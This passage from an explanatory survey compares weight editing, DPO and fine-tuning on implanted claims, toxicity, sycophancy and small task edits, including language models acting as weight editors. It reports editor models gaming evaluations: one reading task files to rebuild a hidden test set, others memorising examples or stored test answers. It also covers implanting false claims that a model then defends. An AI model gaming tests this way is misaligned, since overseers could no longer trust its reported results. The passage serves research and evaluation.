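Prompting and fine-tuning on documents usually passed these tests, except with the most absurd claims. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, so the model had no coherent set of facts to reason from. This fits how the method works, since an edit ties one subject to one object and doesn't touch the subjects of other facts that should change with it.

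The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage in one respect, because each claim came as a description several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into single statements before AlphaEdit could use it. The experiment therefore shows that a collection of separate edits is a poor substitute for a connected account. It is weaker evidence about editing an isolated fact with few consequences, such as the name of a company's new chief executive.

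### Compared with fine-tuning and with a fact in the prompt

"Fine-tuning" covers very different methods in these comparisons, which explains why it comes last in some and first in others. Training one layer on a single sentence, as in the ROME experiments, teaches the model to produce the new object too widely. Training on thousands of varied documents gives it many contexts in which to use the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was a key reason why their version generalised, and it did better than training on paraphrases. (The shape of the update is a separate matter, since fine-tuning can also learn a rank-one change, even from sixteen examples.)

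The gap between editing and fine-tuning can also be large when the target is not a fact. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as nine individual experts would. AlphaEdit matched the expert's exact score more often than LoRA for five of the nine, but by at most 4.9 percentage points. LoRA's largest lead was 25.6 points. Adding the experts' own criteria to the edits mostly lowered accuracy. A person's way of judging has no single subject and object, so there is no obvious choice of k* for the edit.

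A fact in the prompt is the easiest to correct or remove later. But in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the prompted model often abandoned the claim when it was told to answer from common sense and first principles, or when another model argued against the claim for four turns. AlphaEdit's changes did not withstand this pressure either. The model fine-tuned on documents usually maintained the claim and sometimes defended it.

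However, all of those claims were false, and a model that abandons a false claim under questioning is behaving well. Prompting would probably do better on the same test with a true correction, such as an event after the end of the training data, because there would be fewer contradictions to find. The practical difficulty with prompting is that somebody has to supply the right fact with every relevant request. This is easy for a handful of corrections but harder for thousands, which need a search system to pick the relevant ones. Editing the weights avoids the search, but the model needs testing again after each edit.

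## Value vectors and preference fine-tuning compared on toxicity

Reducing toxicity differs from editing a fact because there is no single answer the model should produce. An insult can follow almost any subject and take many forms, so developers usually reduce toxicity by training on examples of better and worse replies. Researchers have compared this kind of training with changes based on value vectors most directly on toxicity, using the same models and often the same training examples.

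### How DPO learns from pairs of answers

Preference data consists of prompts with two answers each, one preferred and one rejected. The older way to use such data takes two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), replaces both stages with a single loss:

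loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives an answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected answer's.

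Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.02, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.5, and the bracket is log 3, or 1.10. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.640.

The formula comes from the older two-stage method. When a model maximises a reward r under the drift penalty, the best solution π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. This term cancels because preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. The language model's probabilities can then replace the reward model.

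Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. With β = 0.1, σ reaches 0.9 only when the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 3.5 billion, which is a factor of three per token over an answer of 20 tokens. DPO can therefore achieve a low loss through a moderate change at every token. The loss does not determine which neurons produce that change.

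### GPT-2 Medium at matched perplexity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO and compared the result with subtracting toxic directions from the original model. They built 24,576 training pairs from Wikipedia sentences. They used GPT-2 to generate a harmless continuation of each sentence, then generated a toxic one by shifting the model's internal states towards what their own toxicity probe detects. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs.

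The test used 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out very toxic text, and Perspective API scored the continuations. F1, the third measure in the table, is the overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the original text. Lee and colleagues scaled each subtraction to roughly match the DPO model's perplexity.

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 | Share of DPO's reduction |
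|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 | – |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.192 | 60% |
| Subtract the main direction of 128 toxic value vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 | 0.193 | 76% |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.193 | 85% |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 | 100% |

DPO reduced toxicity the most, but using a single direction achieved most of that reduction at about the same perplexity. The probe direction may have had an advantage because the probe was also used to create the toxic half of the training pairs.

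The subtractions worked like steering vectors, so the second row doesn't measure how much that value vector's own neuron contributes to toxicity.

### What DPO changed inside the model

DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Weights throughout GPT-2 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. But the neurons with toxic value vectors fired less on the test prompts.

The change came from earlier layers. Lee and colleagues compared the original and trained models' residual streams just before the MLP in layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic value vectors. DPO had shifted the stream in a consistent direction across prompts, away from the states that activate the toxic neuron. In the two-token model, if earlier layers shift the state from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), the neuron's coefficient falls from 2 to 1, so the neuron adds half as much of the same value vector.

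Many tiny changes to value vectors in the earlier layers produced this shift. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they contributed to it because inactive GPT-2 neurons usually have slightly negative coefficients, which reverse the direction of the change. For example, if training changes 1,000 value vectors by −0.01 along some direction, and each neuron has a coefficient of −0.1, the total change along that direction is 1,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01), or +1.

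Llama-2-7B did not show this pattern. Its toxic neurons are gated, so their coefficients are made up of two matches, and both were lower after DPO. DPO reduced the model's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, but F1 also fell, from 0.227 to 0.194. The same training objective can therefore work through different mechanisms and have different side effects.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference model spreads the change so thinly, but they did not test this. Behaviour that training has suppressed can return after small changes to the model.

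### How much the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but the patching results in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* show that this explains only part of the fall in toxicity. The table breaks these results down by model, for neurons with toxic words among their nearest tokens and for the 256 neurons most similar to a toxicity probe. Each share is the drop in toxicity from setting only those neurons' coefficients to their averages in the DPO model, as a fraction of the drop from DPO itself.

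| Model | Neurons with toxic tokens | Share of DPO's reduction | Share from the 256 most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

Toxic neurons therefore account for less than a quarter of DPO's effect even in GPT-2, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. This is compatible with the strong effect of subtracting one toxic value vector, because the vector's direction strongly affects toxicity but many other neurons also write along it.

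The shares are approximate, because the patch combines a change in each neuron's average coefficient with the loss of all variation around it.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues looked for the rest of the effect by comparing each neuron's contribution along the probe direction before and after DPO. In each model, between 52% and 58% of the MLP neurons pushed less towards toxicity after training, and the others pushed more. DPO's effect is the small difference between the total decrease and the total increase, both of which are large.

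Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the coefficient was positive or negative before DPO. The table's examples assume that the value vector has a component of 1 or −1 along the probe direction. The last two columns give each group's share of these neurons.

| Value vector | Coefficient, before → after | Push towards toxicity, before → after | GPT-2 | Llama |
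|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.10 → −0.15 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.50 → −0.55 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

In each example, the push toward toxicity falls by 0.05. The earlier account covers only neurons like those in the first row. The two middle rows contain neurons that already pushed against toxicity and push harder after DPO. The last row contains neurons that promote toxicity even though their value vectors point away from it, because their coefficients are negative. GPT-2's groups are uneven because 87% of its neurons have negative average coefficients, compared with about half in the larger models.

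Yang and colleagues also report that toxic-aligned neurons in these groups became less active and anti-toxic ones more active. This follows from how they chose the groups, because a neuron whose value vector points towards toxicity and hardly changes can contribute less to toxicity only if its coefficient falls. Across all neurons, the change in the coefficient had almost no correlation with the value vector's similarity to the probe (at most 0.004 in any model), so the individual changes look largely random with respect to toxicity.

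The patching results are better evidence that the groups matter. Yang and colleagues patched one group after another in the original models and measured toxicity each time.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic, positive coefficient | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| And anti-toxic, negative coefficient | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
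| And toxic, negative coefficient | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups made GPT-2 and Mistral less toxic than DPO did. This is plausible because the patch omits the neurons that push more towards toxicity after DPO. Patching only those neurons made all four models more toxic.

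The groups' effects do not simply add up, however. In Mistral, patching tens of thousands of toxic neurons with positive coefficients lowered toxicity by 0.005, while patching the 256 neurons most similar to the probe lowered it by 0.052. The neurons interact, so patching the groups in a different order could have changed each group's share of the reduction. In Llama, the four groups contain about 240,000 neurons, over half of the total. The experiment shows that changing them all together is enough, but changing far fewer neurons might also have been enough.

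Treating toxicity as a single direction is a simplification. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues found separate directions for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another.

### Adjusting half the neurons by one per cent

Yang and colleagues then tried to reproduce DPO's effect without using a trained model. Their method needs only the probe and the original model's coefficients. It takes a fraction of the neurons in each group, starting with those whose value vectors are most similar to the probe, and changes each coefficient by 1% of its size:

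- if the value vector is toxic, m becomes m − 0.01 × |m|
- if the value vector is anti-toxic, m becomes m + 0.01 × |m|

The table compares DPO with the setting that adjusts 55% of the neurons. Log perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity, DPO / editing | Log perplexity, DPO / editing | F1, DPO / editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 / 0.203 | 3.15 / 3.08 | 0.195 / 0.183 |
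| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 / 0.241 | 2.69 / 1.96 | 0.221 / 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 / 0.216 | 5.15 / 4.56 | 0.228 / 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 / 0.125 | 2.01 / 1.77 | 0.223 / 0.202 |

The editing method matched or beat DPO on toxicity in every model. It had lower perplexity but also lower F1. When Yang and colleagues adjusted 80% of Llama's neurons, toxicity fell to 0.045 and F1 fell to 0.186.

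The comparison gives editing an advantage because Yang and colleagues measured the coefficients on the same 1,199 prompts they used for the test, whereas DPO trained on continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Editing doesn't require training the language model, but it does require training a probe on labelled comments. A version without a probe used the difference between the average embeddings of five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "peace". At the 55% setting, it reduced toxicity less than DPO did in all four models. Adjusting 80% of the neurons this way cut Llama's toxicity to 0.116 but raised its perplexity from about 7 to 337.

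The published formula can be read in two ways, and only one would let someone save the edit in the weights by scaling the stored value vectors. Scaling would have the same effect if the code multiplies each neuron's coefficient by 0.99 or 1.01 as the model runs, but not if it fixes each coefficient at an adjusted average, as in the patching experiment.

### What the three measures miss

At equal toxicity, Llama's perplexity rose from 7.0 to about 7.1 after editing and 14.7 after DPO. F1, however, fell more after editing (13%) than after DPO (2%).

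Like teacher forcing, perplexity can miss repetition or drift in text the model generates. Wikipedia text also contains few contexts where toxicity is likely, so it is a weak test of whether the model can still discuss abuse or quote an insult when appropriate.

F1 is computed on text the model generates, but it measures how many tokens that text shares with the original continuation, not whether the meaning is similar. If the original sentence continues "the river runs north past two old mills", the output "the river flows north" scores 0.50, and the equally sensible "a stream flows north" scores 0.17. Even the unedited models score only about 0.2. The lower F1 after editing could therefore mean worse text or just different wording.

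The toxicity score has the most serious flaw, because broken text can still score as non-toxic. The classifiers that assign the scores also make errors and differ between studies. Lee and colleagues used Perspective API and Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, so their scores for the original GPT-2, 0.453 and 0.545, are not comparable. Neither study measured whether the models could still follow instructions or answer questions. The Llama result therefore shows a trade-off between two indirect measures of quality and doesn't settle which model writes better.

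### A weight edit against DPO

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, compared DPO with a permanent edit to value vectors. Their method, ProFS, uses the same kind of toxic and harmless pairs as DPO but needs no gradient training:

1. At each layer, subtract the model's internal representation of each harmless text from that of its toxic partner.
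2. Remove the average direction of the harmless texts from these differences, because it carries information about common words and punctuation.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of what remains. For GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues kept two directions, d₁ and d₂, each of length 1.
4. Remove both directions from every value vector in the upper layers: v becomes v − (v · d₁)d₁ − (v · d₂)d₂.

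The last step is the same operation as the loop edit with λ = 1, but applied to all the value vectors from layer 11 of GPT-2 upwards. It suits behaviours that many neurons contribute to, because it doesn't require finding the neurons responsible.

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Training pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
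| ProFS without the second step | 500 | 9.9% | 94.9 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO with a quarter of the data, but it also raised perplexity more. Without its second step, ProFS had the lowest toxicity score but wrote nonsense, so a toxicity score means little by itself. In four larger models, ProFS kept the average score on seven general tests within 0.7 percentage points of the original.

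DPO had little data in this comparison and cut GPT-2's toxicity by 24%. Yang and colleagues gave DPO all 24,576 pairs and cut their toxicity score by 61%, using the same grader. ProFS falls between the two at 44%. The experiments differ in other ways, but ProFS's main advantage seems to be that it needs few examples. Uppaal and colleagues got a clear reduction from 50 pairs.

ProFS also worked almost as well when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the pairs. Swapping a pair turns its difference d into −d, which lies along the same line, so the singular value decomposition finds the same directions. DPO instead trains the model to prefer the toxic text in every swapped pair. But because ProFS ignores the sign of a direction, it also removes whatever pushed against toxicity along that direction.

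Uppaal and colleagues calculated DPO's first step in each down-projection and found that a substantial part of it lay along ProFS's toxic directions, especially in later layers and with more training pairs. This supports their description of ProFS as a cleaned-up version of a single DPO step. A full DPO run takes many steps and also changes the attention layers, so it can make changes that a projection cannot.

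### One direction, many neurons

Other work reduces DPO's effect to a single direction. The difference between the logits of two possible next tokens is h · (e₊ − e₋), where h is the final state and e₊ and e₋ are the output embeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The fastest way to favour the preferred token is therefore to move h along e₊ − e₋.

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO does roughly this for every prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and measured how its final states changed on new prompts. Most changes had a cosine similarity well above 0.9 with the average change. Adding a preference direction to the original model's states also improved its preference scores, but only up to a moderate strength.

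*MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the direction e₊ − e₋ depends on the two tokens, so the formula alone gives no reason to expect one direction across different examples. For whole answers, the formula holds exactly only at the first token where the two answers differ. Raina and colleagues' measurements may still be right for their model, but their result is empirical and does not follow from the loss. A consistent shift in the last layer cannot establish their broader conclusion that DPO teaches a model to behave well without believing in anything.

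Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with a shared direction in the final state, because hundreds of thousands of small changes can add up to a consistent shift. The number of neurons involved in a behaviour therefore doesn't determine the number of directions.

### Safety, faithfulness and sycophancy

DPO's effect on harmful requests is somewhat more concentrated. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) ranked neurons by how much DPO had changed their activity and patched the most changed ones into the pre-DPO model. About 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total in three models, recovered over 90% of DPO's safety effect. The same number of random neurons from the same layers did significantly worse. 20,000 is far fewer than half of the network's neurons, but still thousands of times more than one value vector.

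Opposing effects also occur outside the MLP layers. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) removed the output of each attention layer in Llama-3-8B in turn and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed on 300 questions from the ConFiQA dataset. On 283 questions, at least one layer clearly supported the target while another clearly opposed it. DPO changed the layers' effects considerably and reversed the average effect of eight. After training, 11 of the 32 layers still pushed against the target on average.

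Fine-tuning can also be limited to selected neurons. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried this to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. They used sparse autoencoder features and a probe to choose about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, then fine-tuned only those neurons' weights on answers that did not defer to the user. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer.

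| Training | Language research questions | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| Selected attention heads | 89.8% | 50.1% | 90.4% |
| General fine-tuning on synthetic data | 49.3% | 49.1% | 79.7% |
| Neurons chosen with autoencoder features | 50.0% | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| Neurons chosen with an ordinary probe | 50.3% | 86.4% | 54.0% |

Sycophancy fell sharply on two sets of questions and rose sharply on the third. Scores near 50% are hard to interpret, because a model choosing randomly between the two answers would score about the same. The evidence for the choice of neurons is also weak, because training the neurons selected by the ordinary probe produced a similar pattern of results, even though that probe weighted the neurons very differently.

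### Concentrated and distributed behaviours

In these experiments, toxicity was concentrated in a few directions but spread over many neurons, so editing one toxic value vector is a poor way to remove it. Geva and colleagues reduced toxicity in GPT-2 by keeping the neurons of ten harmless value vectors permanently active, without editing the weights. A lasting edit has to remove the toxic directions from many value vectors at once, as ProFS does. The looping fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B was concentrated in far fewer neurons, since editing eight value vectors in each of two layers repaired most of it.

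A patching curve can show where a behaviour lies between these extremes. Researchers rank the neurons by their contribution and patch or switch off the top 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with random neurons as a control. If most of the change in behaviour occurs within the first hundred neurons, editing individual value vectors is worth trying. If the change takes thousands of neurons but a probe or a set of text pairs gives a clear direction, projecting that direction out of whole layers is more promising, particularly with only a few hundred examples.

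Preference training makes sense when there are thousands of reliable preference pairs, or when no small set of directions captures the behaviour. It doesn't require knowing where in the model the behaviour is, and it can simultaneously adjust neurons that have opposing effects. Its changes are spread thinly across the model, which makes them hard to inspect, so the evidence that the training worked has to come mainly from testing the model's behaviour.

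## Weight edits and fine-tuning compared on the same examples

Most comparisons between edits and fine-tuning use different data for the two methods. For example, ProFS used 500 pairs of texts and DPO used 2,000. A fairer test would give every method the same few examples and test questions. The closest experiments come from research on weight-space programming, in which a strong language model edits a weaker model's weights without gradient training.

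### A language model as the editor

Takehi and colleagues introduced the term in November 2026. Their editor, GPT-6 Astra, could read and overwrite the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B in a Python session and run the model a limited number of times on practice problems. Their main result is the loop edit described earlier, which reverses one direction in 64 value vectors in each of two layers. The edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

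| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. Before the edit, the model usually repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, so it got no credit for problems it could have solved. The edit fixed this on instruction tasks as well as mathematics. Editing had much less effect on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself this way. GPT-6 Astra's edits raised its mathematics score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

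GPT-6 Astra had help finding the fault. Qwen's makers warn about loops in their description of the model, and Wang and colleagues note that the prompt to GPT-6 Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that only one search was run for each budget of model runs, and that a larger budget did not always help. GPT-6 Astra's edit scored 49.0% on IFEval with 10 runs of the small model, but with 25 runs it scored 39.9% on IFEval and only 14.1% on MATH-500.

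The loops occur in the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Qwen ships the model with this mode off. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 in an independent rerun with the mode off and the same token limit. Changing this one setting therefore did about as well as the edit on this test.

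### The same fault repaired with gradients

Syed added the fine-tuning baseline that the original experiment lacked. The method computes the gradient on the model's own correct answers to training problems, selects the weights with the largest gradients, and trains only those. Training between 140 and 139,750 weights took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Fifty training examples were enough. Training 1,398 weights at random positions raised the score only to 16.3%.

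Which edit scores higher depends on how long the model may reason. In Syed's rerun under Takehi and colleagues' settings, which allow about 32,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the full-strength gradient edits scored just under 46%. At 4,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the gradient edit scored 39.5%. The gradient edit stayed ahead at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, probably because it was trained on answers that had reached a correct result, which taught the model to finish early.

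The two edits can also be combined, because they change different parts of the model and neither overwrites the other. Adding the gradient edit at half strength to GPT-6 Astra's edit raised the score by ten points, to 62.2%, with half as many tokens.

### Sixteen searches on two model sizes

One repaired fault is little evidence of how often such searches succeed, so Hu and colleagues ran 16 of them across seven benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra edited versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 9 billion weights. It could test candidate edits on development questions up to 50 times and then had to choose between its best edit and the original weights. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for one search per model and benchmark. An asterisk means that GPT-6 Astra kept the original weights.

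| Benchmark | 0.8B, development | 0.8B, test | 9B, development | 9B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +43.75 | +29.45 | +29.69 | −0.35* |
| Following instructions | +43.75 | +36.72 | +13.89 | +1.85 |
| Science problems | +29.76 | +17.11 | +12.50 | +3.03 |
| Scientific coding | +38.89 | 0.00 | +16.67 | +1.54 |
| Science questions (multiple choice) | +13.67 | +4.42 | +6.25 | +1.01* |
| General knowledge | +7.94 | +0.90* | +4.63 | −0.74* |
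| Medicine | +17.19 | +0.24* | +6.82 | −1.11* |

In the 9B model, the average gain was 12.9 points on the development questions and 0.7 on the test. Some of this gap is expected, because the candidate that scores best on a small set of questions is often partly lucky. GPT-6 Astra sensibly rejected its own edit in six searches. The edit it accepted in scientific coding raised the 9B model's score from 1.54% to 3.08%, which is probably one more task out of 65.

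The larger model also had less to repair, since it already solved almost all of MATH-500.

The mathematics gain of 29.45 points came from the single value vector described earlier. One of the two repeat searches found an edit that gained only 5 points, so a user who runs the search once may get a much smaller gain.

Hu and colleagues also tested the edits on skills they were not made for. The mathematics edit raised the 0.8B model's score on science problems from 1.38% to 21.48%, above the 18.49% from the edit made for science problems. It also raised instruction following from 21.40% to 33.58% but left scientific coding at zero. Because the gains extended beyond mathematics, the edit more likely fixed a fault that affected several skills, such as unfinished answers, than taught the model mathematics. None of these searches included a fine-tuned model for comparison.

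### Six tasks and sixteen examples

Skianis and Likas ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They used six short tasks: giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, translating an English word into French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores almost zero on these tasks when the prompt contains only the input, usually because it repeats the input. They gave every method the same 16 solved examples, then tested the model with no examples in the prompt. They used three random draws of examples for each task and test sets of 114 to 190 items.

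Four frontier models served as editors. They saw the examples, the exact prompt format and the scoring rule, and could run the small model at most 50 times. A filter rejected any code that computed gradients or trained the model. Nobody told them about earlier work on writing tasks into weights. The comparison methods were:

- the unedited model with the 16 examples in its prompt
- ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights
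- LoRA on two attention matrices in every layer
- a rank-one update to one down-projection
- context distillation, which trains the model to answer without the examples as it answers with them

The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks. The "finished" column leaves out searches in which the editor ran out of turns or the provider cut it off, and the last column scores those searches as the editor left them.

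| Method | Weights changed (median) | Accuracy, finished | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 0 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.4 million | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 374,080 | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 545,664 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Rank-one update | 4.4 million | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| LoRA | 22.0 million | 87.9% | 87.9% |
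| Context distillation | 494 million | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 494 million | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The editors and the four training methods tied on accuracy. On the draws that each editor finished, its accuracy differed from theirs by −0.7 to +6.1 points, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The sparsest editor, Claude Fable 5.1, did as well as LoRA while changing about 2,600 times fewer weights.

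That ratio exaggerates the difference in complexity. LoRA changes all 22 million entries of the matrices it modifies, but specifying those changes takes only about 270,000 numbers at rank 4 and 1.1 million at rank 16, the two ranks in the experiment. By this measure, the rank-one update is simpler than Fable's typical edit, with 5,800 numbers against 8,512.

Weight editing and fine-tuning also produce similar outputs. Models edited by the two Claude editors or GPT-6 Astra matched the prompted model's output on 83% to 85% of test items, and fine-tuned models matched it on 81% to 83%. Both kinds of model also repeated some of the prompted model's mistakes.

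### What the editors wrote

Skianis and Likas read 87 finished edits directly from the weights. In 32, the editor had built new neurons with their own keys, like the context-gated neuron described earlier. In 17, it had changed only value vectors in one down-projection and relied on the existing keys. The other 38 changed embeddings or other matrices.

The value-only edits are the closest to value vector editing, although they spread over a whole matrix instead of a few chosen vectors. The 16 that Skianis and Likas analyzed averaged about 88% accuracy, about the same as the trained methods. In 14 of the 16, the edit's main direction alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy. Each editor decided when value vectors were enough, so the edits were not randomly assigned.

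A script that builds the same kind of neuron automatically averaged only 59%. It worked on opposites, capitals and past tenses but reached 37.5% on translation and almost zero on arithmetic. The language models did better because they changed their approach when a vector failed. For translation, one approach was to copy the embeddings of "English" and "French" into the prompt format's "Input" and "Output" tokens. The model then processed each query as an English word followed by a request for the French one, which it could already answer.

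### Unfinished searches and outside knowledge

The training methods always finished, but some of the editors' searches did not. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 of its 18 searches. Its accuracy is higher than that of every training method when only those 14 are counted, but lower than all of them when the other four are included. Gemini 4 Argon finished only one of six searches within the standard 80 turns, so Skianis and Likas gave it 150. GPT-6 Astra finished all 18 of its searches, which took a median of 16 turns and cost about a dollar each.

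Weaker editors were much less dependable. In six searches, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 5.2%. Its edit for opposites got 93.8% of the 16 examples right but only 2.6% of the test items, so it had memorised the examples. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored above 75% on five tasks, but only its translation edit was sound. Its edit for capitals scored 100% but raised perplexity above 10³⁵. In an earlier attempt, DeepSeek opened the files that define the tasks and rebuilt the hidden test set. Skianis and Likas discarded that run and restricted the editors' file access in later runs.

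The frontier editors could also already do the tasks, such as listing opposites and capitals, and in 34 of 69 searches the editor wrote extra examples into its code. Skianis and Likas pooled these examples by task and draw. The pooled examples were correctly labelled and covered a median of 46% of the test inputs, which no editor had seen. So although each method received the same 16 examples, some searches also used others that the editor supplied.

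Two further experiments measured this advantage. In the first, the training methods also received the extra examples outside the test set, which raised LoRA from 87.9% to 90.7% and the rank-one update to 89.1%. In the second, the editors had only the 16 examples. Over three draws, Gemini 4 Argon fell to 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra to 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for the four training methods. Fable 5.1 scored 79.5% on the one draw it ran.

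GPT-6 Astra's largest drop was on adding seven, from 100% to 55%. In one of its normal searches on that task, it had built the edit from every number between 0 and 999, computing the answers in code. Most editors therefore do worse than fine-tuning when they are held strictly to the data.

Outside knowledge is still a practical advantage when there are no labelled examples. Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon a one-sentence task description and 16 inputs without answers. Because Gemini supplied the answers itself, it finished 14 of 18 searches, and those edits averaged 94% on the test. Ordinary fine-tuning cannot start from unlabelled inputs, though a strong model could label them first, which nobody tested here.

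However, the inputs Gemini sees have to be separate from the test inputs. In another version, Gemini saw the test inputs and got all of them right. On 30 items it had not seen, the same edits scored 0% to 17% for opposites, capitals and translation, because Gemini had stored the answers one by one.

### Failure on new wordings

The edits' clearest weakness appeared when the prompt changed. The test prompts put the query after "Input:" and asked for the answer after "Output:". Skianis and Likas also tried the same queries in a question-and-answer format. The third column of the table shows how far accuracy fell on the other five tasks when the prompt included 16 examples of those tasks.

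| Method | Accuracy with the new wording | Loss on other tasks (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89% | 0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13% | 6.3 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31% | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16% | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 7.3 | 17.5 |
| Rank-one update | 48% | 6.9 | 17.5 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 56% | 11.1 | 17.5 |
| LoRA | 60% | 12.6 | 18.5 |
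| Context distillation | 62% | 7.0 | 17.5 |

A change of format that hardly affects the prompted model makes most of the edits useless. The activations reported earlier showed that the edited neurons' keys respond to the format, so the neurons don't activate when it changes. The trained methods lose less, but still between about 30% and 45% of their accuracy. LoRA had a broader effect, but it also raised perplexity more than any other method in the table.

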